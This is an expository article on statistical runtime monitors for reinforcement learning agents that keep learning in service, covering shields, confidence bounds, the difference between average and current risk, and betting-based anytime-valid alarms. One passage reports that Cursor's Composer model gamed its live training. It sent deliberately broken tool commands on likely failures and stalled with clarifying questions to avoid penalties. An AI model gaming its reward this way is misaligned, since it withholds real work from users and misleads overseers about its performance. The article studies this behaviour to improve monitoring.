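# Monitoring the safety of a reinforcement learning agent that keeps learning after deployment: statistical guarantees and their limits

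## What a monitor of a learning agent does

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make decisions by trial and error. The agent acts in its environment and receives a number, called the reward, that measures how good the outcome was. Some agents keep learning after deployment, so their behaviour changes while people rely on them. A runtime monitor is a separate program that observes such an agent while it runs and outputs a verdict, such as an alarm or an interval for the probability of an accident. A statistical monitor also gives a limit on how often its verdicts may be wrong. That limit is hard to guarantee when the agent keeps learning, because much of the monitor's evidence then comes from earlier versions of the agent.

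### Policies, episodes and violations

The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a drone that has to deliver a package without hitting a building. The drone moves on a grid, and in each cell it can head north, east, south or west. Wind makes the result uncertain. From one cell close to a building, the action "north" takes the drone to the free cell ahead with probability p and into the building with probability 1 − p.

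A model of this kind is called a Markov decision process. It specifies the possible states (here the cells), the actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and the reward. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The model, a starting point and a policy together determine every other probability, including the probability that a delivery ends in a crash. A new policy can therefore change the crash probability even if the wind and the buildings stay the same.

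An episode is one bounded run of the agent, such as a single delivery. A violation is an event that the safety specification forbids, such as a crash. The specification is independent of the reward, so an agent can receive more reward per episode while committing more violations. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not guarantee safety at any stage. The agent has to explore by trying actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict, and even the actions it currently rates best may be unsafe.

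### Agents that change in service

Most deployed agents have stopped learning. In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) call the usual practice "train-then-fix". Developers train a policy, freeze it, and retrain once performance has dropped too far. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, used a frozen policy, as did the agents that steered stratospheric balloons and controlled experimental fusion reactors.

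Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has a model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with one key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that in September 2025 the model was handling over 400 million requests a day, and that Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next one. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so the policy with the highest reward displays a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The training method, policy gradient, lets the policy act partly at random and then makes the actions that earned high rewards more likely.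 The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

The policy gradient calculation is correct only for data that the current policy produced, a requirement that matters for monitors too. After an update, Cursor has samples from the previous policy and must release the new one to users to get fresh samples. At 400 million requests a day, it can collect about 33 million samples in two hours. Few physical systems can collect new data nearly that fast.

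By March 2026 Cursor had extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks, and was releasing a new version as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a battery of tests that each version must pass before release, and two unwanted behaviors that Composer learned from live training. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer had sent an invalid command to one of its tools, and Composer learned to send broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then went unpenalized. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. It made fewer and fewer edits until engineers saw the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward. Safety records can create the same problem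 as the discarded examples. If a record leaves out some class of runs, and training draws on that record, learning can push the agent into that class.

Physical robots have begun to learn in a similar way. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one shared policy on 16 two-armed robots while the robots restocked grocery shelves, brewed tea and packed shoes. In a four-hour session that produced about 60 robot-hours of data, the central computer sent all the robots a new policy every 50 training steps. The longer tasks take three to five minutes, so 60 hours allow at most 720 to 1,200 runs of that length, divided among successive policies.

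Behdin and colleagues argue that an agent should keep learning after deployment wherever the world is too complex for it to master and a trustworthy reward signal is still available. To the objection that a frozen policy is safer because testers can examine it exhaustively and catalogue its failures before release, they reply that parts wear out, demand shifts and rules change, so a frozen policy either decays or needs people to step in. This seems right, but it shows only that a frozen policy needs monitoring too, not that a changing policy is any easier to vouch for. The ride-hailing company Lyft has matched drivers to riders with a continually learning system since 2021. Its engineers, quoted by Behdin and colleagues, conceded that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and the company ran long experiments that alternated between policies before it released the system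 worldwide.

Periodic retraining doesn't avoid the problem. The new policy starts with no record of its own, whether the agent updates itself every two hours or engineers retrain it every quarter.

### What a monitor sees, and what it cannot do

A monitor's input is the observed history, which includes the states, actions and violations so far. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) describes an early monitor for reinforcement learning, applied to an agent that chose the picture quality of streamed video. The monitor used the history to decide whether the agent's next decision was reliable. If it wasn't, the system switched to a simple, well-tried rule. The paper compares three warning signs: how far recent network conditions departed from those in training, how much five trained copies of the agent disagreed, and how much five trained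 copies of its estimate of future reward disagreed.

All three are signs of unfamiliarity or doubt, not necessarily of danger. An agent may cope well with conditions it has never met, as Rotman and colleagues point out, and it may fail in familiar ones. A statistical safety monitor instead counts violations and reports a conclusion such as "the risk per episode is at most 1.5%" or "the risk has passed the limit", with an error probability.

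Verification before deployment tries to establish by proof or exhaustive analysis that a system is safe. This does not work for a learning agent, at least in its simple form. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) observe in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* that the agent's behaviour is not known in advance and so cannot be verified, even if it would have been safe. Verification is difficult even for neural networks that have stopped learning. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) note in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that verification methods do not scale to large networks and that some features of the environment come to light only in operation. When that happens, they propose estimating reliability from recorded runtime data, for example the probability that the system will run for the next hour without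 failure.

Unlike a monitor, a shield intervenes between the agent and the environment. It either offers the agent only safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. It needs a model of at least the parts of the environment that affect safety. If it has a correct worst-case model, a shield can rule out safety violations whatever policy the agent learns. With a probabilistic model, it calculates for each action the lowest probability of a safety violation within a set number of steps, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. It blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold.

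Because of that last assumption, the shield can let the agent exceed its risk limit. Koenighofer and colleagues give an example in which the probability of disaster over four steps must not exceed 10%. A policy meets this limit if it takes a certain risky action at most once. The shield evaluates each step afresh and allows the action because safe behaviour afterwards would keep the total within 10%. It can do so at every step, so the agent may take the risk four times and break the limit.

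A violation monitor needs no model of the environment, and it measures what the agent does. But it does not prevent violations by itself, and it detects a dangerous policy mostly from the harm the policy has already done.

### A robot in a warehouse

MIT's *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly* describes a method, developed with the firm Symbotic, that uses reinforcement learning to decide which of several hundred robots should go first. A simpler example with one warehouse robot is enough for the rest of the discussion. The robot carries goods from shelf to packing station, and each delivery is an episode. Some areas of the floor are closed, perhaps because people are working there, and entering one is a violation. The operator tolerates a 2% risk of a violation per episode. After every 100 deliveries, learning replaces the robot's policy with a new one. The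 monitor sees each route and records every entry into a closed area.

Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when it counts five or more violations in a block of 100 deliveries. A robot with a risk of exactly 2% is within the limit and will commit two violations per block on average, but by chance it will commit five or more in about 5% of blocks. Each of these blocks triggers a false alarm, since the risk is acceptable. If the true risk is 4%, twice the limit, the count stays below five in about 63% of blocks, and each of these is a missed alarm. Lowering the threshold to three violations reduces the missed alarms to 23% but increases the false alarms to 32%. No threshold makes both rates small with 100 deliveries, which would require more data or a larger gap between acceptable and unacceptable risk.

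A monitor can raise a false alarm, which stops a safe robot, or miss a real danger, which leaves a dangerous robot among people. The operator decides which error to tolerate. Most of the methods that follow fix the probability of one error in advance and then try to make the other as rare as the data allow.

### What "95% confidence" means

A monitor may also report a bound, such as "the risk is at most 1%, with 95% confidence". The 95% describes the method that produced the bound. Whatever the true risk is, the method gives a bound below it in at most 5% of uses. If a thousand warehouses each ran the same monitor once, we would expect at most about 50 to get a bound below their robot's true risk, and those warehouses would not know that their bound was too low.

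The bound treats the robot's risk as a fixed but unknown number, and only the violations that occur are random. The 95% is therefore not the probability that this particular robot's risk is below 1%, although it is easy to misread it that way. The guarantee also covers only a single check of the data, after a number of episodes chosen in advance. A monitor that recalculates the bound after every delivery has many more chances to be wrong.

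### The rule of three

The simplest bound of this kind is for a robot that has never committed a violation. Let it complete n episodes, and assume that the episodes are independent and that each carries the same risk p. An episode is clean with probability 1 − p, so all n are clean with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is large, a long clean record is very unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the probability of a clean record has fallen to 5%:

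(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so taking logarithms of both sides of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives −np ≈ ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0, or p ≈ 3/n. This is called the rule of three. It is slightly conservative because 1 − p is never more than e^(−p). If the risk per episode is 3/n, the probability of n clean episodes is therefore at most e^(−3), or 4.98%.

The bound has 95% confidence because it can be wrong only if the true risk is above 3/n and the record is still clean. For any such risk, a clean record occurs less than 5% of the time.

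For the warehouse robot, 300 clean deliveries support an upper bound of 1% on the risk (0.99% by the exact formula). Supporting a bound at the tolerated 2% requires 149 clean deliveries, or 150 by the rule of three. A hundred are too few because the bound is then still 2.95%.

These calculations assume that the risk is the same in every episode, but a policy update can change it. Suppose the robot's first two policies never enter a closed area, while the third does so in 2.5% of deliveries. Ten deliveries after the second update, the monitor has recorded 210 episodes. The record is still clean with probability 0.975¹⁰, about 78%, and in that case the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.4%, below the true risk of 2.5%. The method's nominal error rate is 5%, but here it fails more than three times out of four. Discarding the data at each update would restore the assumption of equal risk,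 as long as nothing else in the warehouse changed, but the monitor would then need 149 clean deliveries from a policy that lasts for only 100.

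## Which risk is being estimated: past, present or future

In the last warehouse example, the rule of three gave an upper bound of 1.4% for a robot whose newest policy had a risk of 2.5%. The bound was correct for the average risk over the whole record, which was 0.12% because 200 of the 210 deliveries carried no risk and the other ten carried 2.5% each. The monitor's designer has to choose whether to estimate a learning agent's past or present risk, because a statement about one may not be true of the other.

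### Five quantities

Number the episodes 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let Xᵢ be 1 if episode i contains a violation and 0 if it does not. Assume that the policy changes only between episodes, as in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), which describes a way to test safety proofs at run time. The risk of episode i is the probability of a violation at the moment the episode begins:

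rᵢ = P(Xᵢ = 1 | everything up to the start of episode i).

"Everything" includes the agent's latest policy, even if the monitor sees only the actions. The monitor observes each Xᵢ but never an rᵢ.

After t episodes, the observed violation rate is the share of them that contained a violation:

Vₜ = (X₁ + … + Xₜ) / t.

The monitor can simply count this. The running average risk has the same form, with the risk of each episode in place of its outcome:

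Aₜ = (r₁ + … + rₜ) / t.

The current risk is rₜ₊₁, the probability that the policy now in use commits a violation in its next episode. An operator deciding whether the robot may start another delivery needs this number.

The future risk, if learning continues, is the risk of an episode h steps ahead, averaged over everything that learning and the environment might do before then:

Fₜ(h) = E[rₜ₊ₕ | everything up to the end of episode t].

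With h = 1, the future risk is the current risk. For larger h, it can average over policies with very different risks. Suppose the next update has a 90% chance of producing a policy with a risk of 0.5% and a 10% chance of producing one with a risk of 10%. The future risk just after the update is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.45%. This is below the 2% limit, even though there is a 10% chance that the robot's risk will soon be five times the limit.

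The last quantity is the risk of the present episode given what has happened in it. After s steps of episode t + 1 it is

qₛ = P(Xₜ₊₁ = 1 | everything up to step s of episode t + 1).

The risk of a single episode starts at the current risk and ends at 0 or 1. Suppose the current risk is 2%, and one delivery in ten goes down an aisle beside a closed area. If the risk is 15.5% for deliveries that enter the aisle and 0.5% for the others, the average is 0.1 × 15.5% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 2%. When the robot turns into the aisle, the risk of that episode rises to 15.5%, but the policy is still within the limit.

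Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, draw similar distinctions for a sequence of coin tosses in which the coin may change. If heads stands for a violation, a coin's bias corresponds to an episode's risk. Their "outcome fairness" is the share of heads so far, "bias fairness" is the average bias of the coins tossed, and "current fairness" is the bias of the latest coin. A prediction horizon extends each measure into the future.

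### When the quantities coincide

If the policy and the environment are both fixed and each episode starts afresh, every rᵢ equals the same number p. The running average risk, the current risk and the future risk at any horizon are then all p. Cano and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a single unchanging coin. A monitor can therefore estimate p from the whole record and apply the estimate to past episodes, the next episode or episodes a year from now. The observed rate differs from p by chance and approaches it as episodes accumulate. Risk still rises and falls within an episode, depending on what happens during that delivery.

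These equalities no longer hold after a policy update or a change in the environment. If the operator closes another aisle, a robot with a frozen policy may start to commit violations there, which would make its current risk differ from its average. Between changes, the current risk and the near-future risk are still equal, which for the warehouse robot means for at most 100 deliveries at a time.

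The observed rate, however, stays close to the running average risk whatever the learner does. Given the past, rᵢ is by definition the expected value of Xᵢ, so the difference Xᵢ − rᵢ has an expected value of zero, even if the learner chose its policy in response to earlier violations. The differences from separate episodes are therefore uncorrelated and tend to cancel, and the standard deviation of Vₜ − Aₜ is at most 1/(2√t). *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) presents the same fact as a game in which a forecaster names the true risk before each outcome and the average forecasting error tends to zero.

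The running average risk is therefore the hidden quantity that a monitor can estimate with the fewest assumptions. In *Alignment Monitoring*, Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025) estimate an average of this kind without restricting how the environment behaves, and they note that without such restrictions little can be said beyond the record "thus far". However, as Timans and colleagues point out, a monitor cannot work out the risk at any particular step from the running average alone.

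### Two averages that mislead

Suppose the warehouse robot has made 1,000 deliveries under ten policies. The first nine policies each had a risk of 1%, and the tenth has a risk of 10%. The tenth policy has finished its 100 deliveries but is still in place. The running average risk is

(900 × 1% + 100 × 10%) / 1,000 = 1.9%.

The running average is under the 2% limit, but the current risk is five times the limit. Even if the average were measured exactly, relying on it would let the robot keep running when it should stop.

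If the tenth policy stayed in use, the average would pass 2% after another 13 deliveries. That delay is short, but it grows with the length of the good record. After n deliveries at 1% risk, a policy with a 10% risk can make n/8 deliveries before the average reaches 2%. If n is 9,000, that means 1,125 deliveries and about 112 violations. Cano and colleagues prove that, in general, such an average can move by at most 1/t at step t. After 1,000 episodes, one more episode can shift the average by at most about a tenth of a percentage point, whereas an update can move the current risk from 1% to 10% at once.

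Now reverse the history. The first policy had a risk of 20% for 100 deliveries, and the nine since then have had a risk of 0.5%. The running average risk is

(100 × 20% + 900 × 0.5%) / 1,000 = 2.45%.

The average risk is above the 2% limit, although the robot's current risk is a quarter of that limit. The safe policies would have to make another 300 deliveries, for a total of 1,200, to bring the average down to 2%. An operator who shut the robot down because of this average would be responding to a policy the robot no longer uses.

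The monitor records violations, not the underlying risks, so chance adds further uncertainty. In the first history, the expected count is 19 violations, with a standard deviation of about four. In about 35% of such histories, the count would exceed 20 and put even the observed rate over the limit. The record also contains evidence that the average discards. The last 100 deliveries should include about ten violations, and the earlier alarm rule, five or more in a block of 100, would detect the tenth policy about 98% of the time.

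Averaging over only recent episodes is a compromise. Cano and colleagues describe the running average and the current value as two ends of a spectrum and suggest discounting older data to get something in between. Timans and colleagues use sliding windows in their experiments and find that a shorter window reacts sooner but makes false alarms more likely. When a window spans an update, its average combines episodes from the old and new policies, so it doesn't estimate the risk of either one.

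The same arithmetic appears in research on safe reinforcement learning. Much of this research uses constrained Markov decision processes, which add a limit on some expected cost to the usual model. Many of its guarantees limit the total excess over all episodes, so an episode below the limit can offset one above it. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) calls this "cancel safety". In the first history, the 900 good deliveries total 9 expected violations under the limit and the 100 bad ones total 8 over it, so the sum is −1 and the learner passes. A stricter measure adds up only the amounts over the limit, which gives 8.

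In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) do not consider cancellation, where safe episodes offset unsafe ones, to be safe in practice, and they designed a learning algorithm whose guarantee does not rely on it. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) points out that an algorithm can meet a guarantee on its average policy while being fully unsafe in half of its episodes. Under the algorithm proposed in that paper, the share of episodes that exceed the limit by any fixed margin shrinks towards zero as learning continues.

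These stronger guarantees are useful, but they don't measure the current risk. In the second history, the strict measure is 18 expected violations over the limit, and it stays at 18 no matter how safely the robot behaves now. A guarantee that bad episodes will become rare also doesn't show whether the next episode will be bad.

Multiplying the running average by t gives the expected number of violations by the policies so far. This is useful to an insurer, or to an engineer comparing two learning methods, but the running average is a poor basis for deciding whether to let the robot continue.

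### Another run would have had another average

The running average risk depends on what happened during learning, whereas ordinary statistics usually estimates a fixed quantity, such as the share of defective parts in a shipment. Each rᵢ depends on the policy the learner had reached by episode i, and that policy depends on earlier accidents, detours and random choices. If the same learning program started again in an identical warehouse, it would probably pass through different policies and have a different running average.

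More data does not always remove the difference. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (Zhang, Closser and colleagues, 2024) studies bandits, simple reinforcement learners that choose an action without planning ahead. It looks at their use in health trials, such as one in which an app learns when to send messages that encourage toothbrushing. One of the paper's examples has two rounds. In the first, the algorithm treats each person with probability one half, and the treatment has no effect. In the second, the treatment lowers the reward by 0.25, perhaps because people have grown tired of it.

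After the first round, an "ε-greedy" algorithm favours whichever option has done better. The options were equally good, so the choice depends on noise. With ε = 0.1, the algorithm gives the favoured option to 95% of people. The average reward over the two rounds is about −0.119 if it favours treatment and about −0.006 if it favours no treatment. Each happens in half of the trials, so no trial has an average near the overall mean of −0.0625. Enrolling more people makes the measured difference between the options smaller, but either option is still equally likely to come out ahead. When Zhang and colleagues simulated 500 trials with 100,000 people in each, the average reward still varied from trial to trial.

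They trace the problem to the abrupt switch from one option to the other, and prove that algorithms avoid it if their policies converge to the same policy across repeated trials. Boltzmann sampling, for example, avoids the abrupt switch by choosing options that look nearly equal with nearly equal probability. This is a good reason to choose such a learner where one is available. But the result holds as the number of people in each trial grows large, and a single robot that changes its policy every 100 deliveries is far from meeting that condition.

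An agent's long-run risk can also depend on chance events early in its deployment. Suppose that two routes look equally fast during a robot's first 100 deliveries and that chance decides which one it adopts for good. The risk is 0.5% on one route and 3.5% on the other. Across many robots the average is 2%, exactly at the limit, but half of the robots are well over it. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) give a similar example with coins in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Picking a coin at random and then tossing only that coin is fair in expectation, but every run is heavily biased. They therefore define fairness by the long-run average on the run that the monitor is watching.

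For a learning agent, a 95% interval for the running average risk means that, in at least 95% of possible histories, the interval contains that history's own average risk. The interval does not apply to a second robot running the same learning program, even if the two robots started out identical.

### Monitors for fixed and changing properties

Work by Thomas Henzinger, Mahyar Karimi, Konstantin Kueffner and Kaushik Mallik on runtime fairness monitors shows what is needed to move from an estimate about the past to one about the present. Fairness here means that a system, such as a bank's lending software, treats two groups of people alike. Monitoring fairness is statistically similar to monitoring safety, because in both cases the monitor has to infer hidden probabilities from one long record. The researchers have built separate monitors for properties that stay fixed and for properties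 that change over time.

The fixed version, in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, assumes that the events come from a Markov chain whose transition probabilities are unknown but never change. After each event, the monitor outputs an interval for a quantity such as the difference between two groups' chances of getting a loan. If the full state of the chain is observable, the method requires few further assumptions. If part of the state is hidden, the chain must already have reached its stationary distribution, its long-run pattern, and the monitor must be given an upper limit on the mixing time, roughly the number of steps until the starting state has little effect on the current one. The designer can choose intervals that are each correct with a stated probability, or the stronger guarantee that all of them are correct together with a stated probability.

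Cano and colleagues use two coins to show why the mixing time matters. As before, one coin lands heads more often and the other lands tails more often, but now the process occasionally switches between them. In the long run it produces equal numbers of heads and tails. A monitor that assumed a single fixed coin would report a bias with high confidence after a long stretch of flips from one of them.

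Guarding against this mistake takes many more observations. For a fixed coin, the standard bound has a margin of error of √(ln(2/δ)/(2t)), where t is the number of tosses and δ is the permitted error probability. At 95% confidence, a margin of one percentage point takes about 18,400 tosses. For a simple property of a partly hidden chain, the bound in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* multiplies that number by nine times the mixing time. If the mixing time is 10 steps, about 1.7 million observations are needed. Both bounds use little more than the fact that each outcome lies between 0 and 1, so they are loose for rare events, but a more refined bound would still have to allow for the hidden state.

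A learning agent does not fit this model, because an update changes the transition probabilities. Treating the current policy as part of the hidden state would work only if the chain kept returning to the same policies in stable proportions, and a learner that is making progress does not return to its old policies.

*Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor for properties that change over time. The monitor uses the whole record to estimate the property's present value. The key assumption is a known "change function", which gives the amount each observed event shifts the expected value of the next observation. The starting value may be unknown.

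The introductory example is a coin whose initial bias is unknown. The bias rises by a known amount after each head and falls by the same amount after each tail. The monitor keeps a running total of these shifts. It subtracts the total before each toss from that toss's outcome, so that every toss provides evidence about the initial bias. It averages the results and adds the current total to estimate the present bias. Old tosses remain useful because the shifts are known exactly and can be corrected for.

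To apply the same calculation to the warehouse robot, suppose, unrealistically, that each update is known to lower the risk by 0.2 percentage points, and that the monitor has counted 29 violations in 1,000 deliveries under ten policies, a rate of 2.9%. The accumulated reduction rose from 0 under the first policy to 1.8 points under the tenth and averaged 0.9, so the estimated initial risk is 2.9% + 0.9% = 3.8%. Subtracting 1.8 points gives an estimated current risk of 2.0%.

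If the assumed improvement did not happen and the risk was 2.9% all along, the monitor will still report about 2.0%. As data accumulate, the estimate falls another tenth of a percentage point below the truth with each update, while the interval around it narrows.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the method in two simulations whose design makes the change function known. In the first, a bank lends to members of two groups, and the monitor tracks the difference between the groups' average credit scores. Within the limits of the scale, a repaid loan raises the borrower's score by one point and a default lowers it by one point, so each such event moves the average of a group of N people by 1/N. The monitor's output matched the true difference throughout, and each estimate took about 3 microseconds. Monitoring also showed that a policy that simply maximised the bank's reward led to a fairer distribution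 of scores in the long run than one designed to give eligible applicants in both groups equal chances.

In the second simulation, an agent divides a limited number of inspections among several locations. Incidents become rarer in the locations it inspects and more common in the others, by amounts given to the monitor. The monitor compares the chances of discovering an incident in two of the locations. It again produced usable intervals while the underlying rates changed, taking about 28 microseconds per estimate. In both simulations, the guarantee applies to the interval at each moment separately, not to the whole series of intervals at once.

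The method makes no assumption about the policy of the bank or of the inspecting agent, so either could be learning, but it is not readily suited to monitoring a reinforcement learning agent's current risk. In the lending example, the monitored quantity is a property of the population, and each repayment or default reveals how it has changed. The agent's current risk is a property of its policy. An update may alter thousands of the policy's parameters at once, and neither the monitor nor the engineers have a rule for calculating how those changes affect the probability of a violation. Henzinger and colleagues list relaxing the need to know such a rule as a task for future work.

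No monitor can handle every quantity in the framework of Cano and colleagues without some restriction on how the probabilities can change, and in particular none can bound the future risk. To estimate the current risk, a monitor must either use only data from the current policy or assume something about how that policy differs from earlier ones.

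## Guarantees that survive constant checking

An ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a single planned check, but a runtime monitor recalculates after every delivery, and the operator acts as soon as a result looks bad.

### What repeated checks do to an ordinary interval

The earlier alarm rule triggers at five or more violations in a block of 100 deliveries. For a robot with a risk of exactly 2%, the chance of a false alarm is 5.1% in one block. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.949¹⁰, or about 41%, in ten blocks and 93% in fifty.

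When each interval uses the whole record, the chance of at least one miss grows more slowly, because successive intervals share most of their data. If averages are roughly normally distributed, a 95% interval checked at five evenly spaced times misses the true mean at least once with probability 14%. The probability is 32% at fifty checks and rises to 100% with endless checking. The 100% figure follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far an average strays from the true mean. After t observations the distance, measured in standard errors, keeps returning to about √(2 ln ln t). That is 2.0 at a thousand observations and 2.3 at a million, and it grows without limit, while an ordinary 95% interval extends only 1.96 standard errors in each direction. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, simulated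 10,000 runs of 100,000 coin tosses each, and the share of runs in which the ordinary interval had missed at least once climbed well past 5%.

Scientists make the same mistake. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team behind a famous study of "power posing" tested about 25 people, checked the result, and then added 10, 7 and 5 more, checking along the way. In a survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding to collect more data. Disapproval has not stopped the practice, so Ramdas and colleagues want methods that allow it. Monitoring needs such methods even more than science does, because it requires constant checking.

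The rule of three remains valid under repeated checking as long as the risk is constant and no violation has occurred. If the true risk is p, the bound 3/n is too low only once n exceeds 3/p, and the chance of reaching that point without a violation is less than 5%, however often anyone checks. After the first violation, a different formula applies, and each new delivery adds another chance that its bound will be too low.

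### A score built from bets

Suppose the monitor tests the hypothesis that every episode's risk is at most 2%. It starts with a score of 1, which we can treat as a gambler's wealth, and before each delivery it bets that a violation will occur. If the stake is λ, the delivery multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(Xᵢ − 0.02),

where Xᵢ is 1 for a violation and 0 for a clean delivery. With λ = 1.53, a violation multiplies the wealth by 2.5 and a clean delivery multiplies it by 0.969. Any stake from 0 to 50 keeps the wealth from going negative.

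Given everything that happened before the delivery, the expected value of this factor is 1 + λ(rᵢ − 0.02), where rᵢ is the episode's risk, and it is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. The wealth after t deliveries is the product of the t factors, so no strategy can make it grow on average while the hypothesis holds. A nonnegative score that starts at 1 and has this property is called a test supermartingale. If the wealth becomes large, either the gambler was lucky or the hypothesis is false.

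Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, bounds the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α. If the hypothesis is true, that probability is at most α, even over an endless run. A monitor that raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

*On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) presents the result as a version of Markov's inequality that holds over all times at once. Markov's inequality implies that a nonnegative quantity with an average of at most 1 is 20 or more at most 5% of the time, because otherwise those cases alone would push the average above 1. Suppose the gambler stops betting as soon as the wealth reaches 20. Stopping means staking nothing from then on, which is also a fair bet, so the expected wealth after any fixed number n of deliveries is still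 at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the wealth after n deliveries is 20 or more with probability at most 5%. Because the wealth stays fixed once it reaches 20, the probability that it reaches 20 at any point up to then is also at most 5%. This limit is the same for every n, so it also holds for a run without end.

### What may depend on the past

The proof requires only that each bet's expected payoff, given everything before the episode, is at most 1. Episodes need not be independent or have the same risk. The guarantee therefore holds even if the agent changes its policy after a violation or adapts to the monitor's earlier bets and verdicts. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) uses the same mathematics to compare weather and baseball forecasts, and its guarantee holds even if a hostile opponent chooses the probability of each event after seeing all past events and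 the latest forecasts.

The monitor may also choose each stake based on the record so far. It can raise the stake after a run of violations or bet nothing while the robot is doing well. But it must choose the stake before observing the outcome, and it must not drop a delivery from the record because of how it ended. Cursor discarded training examples in which Composer had sent invalid commands, and doing the same to a monitor's record would break the second rule.

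For this hypothesis, choosing a betting monitor over another kind need not delay the alarm. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, study monitors that test whether a system's behaviour fits the range of probabilities a model allows. They prove that for every monitor with a valid limit on false alarms, there is a betting monitor that raises its alarm no later, whatever is observed. The theorem requires the allowed probabilities to form a convex set with finitely many corners, as the range from 0 to 2% does.

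### How long the alarm takes

The limit on false alarms holds for any stakes, but the speed of detection depends on them. Suppose the robot's true risk is 5%. Betting everything on a violation would multiply the wealth by 50 if one occurred, for an expected payoff of 2.5, but the first clean delivery would reduce the wealth to zero permanently. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and recommend maximising the expected logarithm of the wealth instead. Logarithms turn the product of payoffs into a sum, so the average logarithm of the payoff per delivery determines long-run growth.

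The bet with the fastest growth pays, for each outcome, its probability at the true risk divided by its probability at the limit. That is 0.05/0.02 = 2.5 for a violation and 0.95/0.98 = 0.969 for a clean delivery, the payoffs in the example above. The average gain in log-wealth is

0.05 × ln 2.5 + 0.95 × ln 0.969 ≈ 0.0163 per delivery.

For the wealth to reach 20, its logarithm has to rise from 0 to ln 20 ≈ 3.0, which takes about 3.0/0.0163 ≈ 184 deliveries. By then the robot has committed about nine violations. The true average is slightly higher, between 184 and 240 deliveries, because the violation that triggers the alarm usually pushes the wealth past 20.

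The same calculation for other risks, each with its own best bet, gives the following approximate figures.

| True risk | Gain in log-wealth per delivery | Deliveries before the alarm | Violations by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.0022 | 1,350 | 41 |
| 5% | 0.0163 | 184 | 9 |
| 10% | 0.084 | 36 | 4 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 10 | 2 |

If the true risk is only slightly over the limit, dozens of violations will occur before the monitor detects it. The permitted false-alarm rate affects detection time less than how far the risk exceeds the limit. At a true risk of 5%, detection takes about 283 deliveries and 14 violations with a permitted rate of 1%, and 99 deliveries and five violations with a rate of 20%.

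The true risk is unknown, so the monitor may use the wrong bet. The best bet against a 10% risk multiplies the wealth by 5 after a violation and by 0.918 after a clean delivery. If the true risk is 5%, the log-wealth falls slightly on average, and the wealth may never reach 20. The monitor can instead split its initial wealth equally between this bet and the best bet against a 5% risk. The total is always at least half of what either bet alone would have earned, so the log-wealth is behind by at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69, or about 43 extra deliveries when the true risk is 5%. Kurečka and colleagues spread the wealth over 300 such bets and prove that the disadvantage against the best single bet grows only with the logarithm of time.

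Their example of an agent on a windy line of 13 cells shows how much learning the bets can delay an alarm. In the model, each intended move, left or right, succeeds with a probability between 65% and 85%. A rightward wind changes this to 95% for moves right and 55% for moves left. A gambler who knew about the wind would raise the alarm after about 130 steps if the agent usually tried to go left. A monitor that bet according to the agent's position and its next position took about 350 steps, and one that learned separately for each cell and direction took about 2,100.

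A long safe record can also delay the alarm. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 deliveries at a risk of 0.5% while the monitor keeps placing the bet designed for 5%. The log-wealth falls by about 26. If the risk then rises to 5%, it takes about 1,800 more deliveries for the wealth to recover and reach 20, during which the robot commits about 90 violations. Lower stakes during the safe period would avoid most of this loss.

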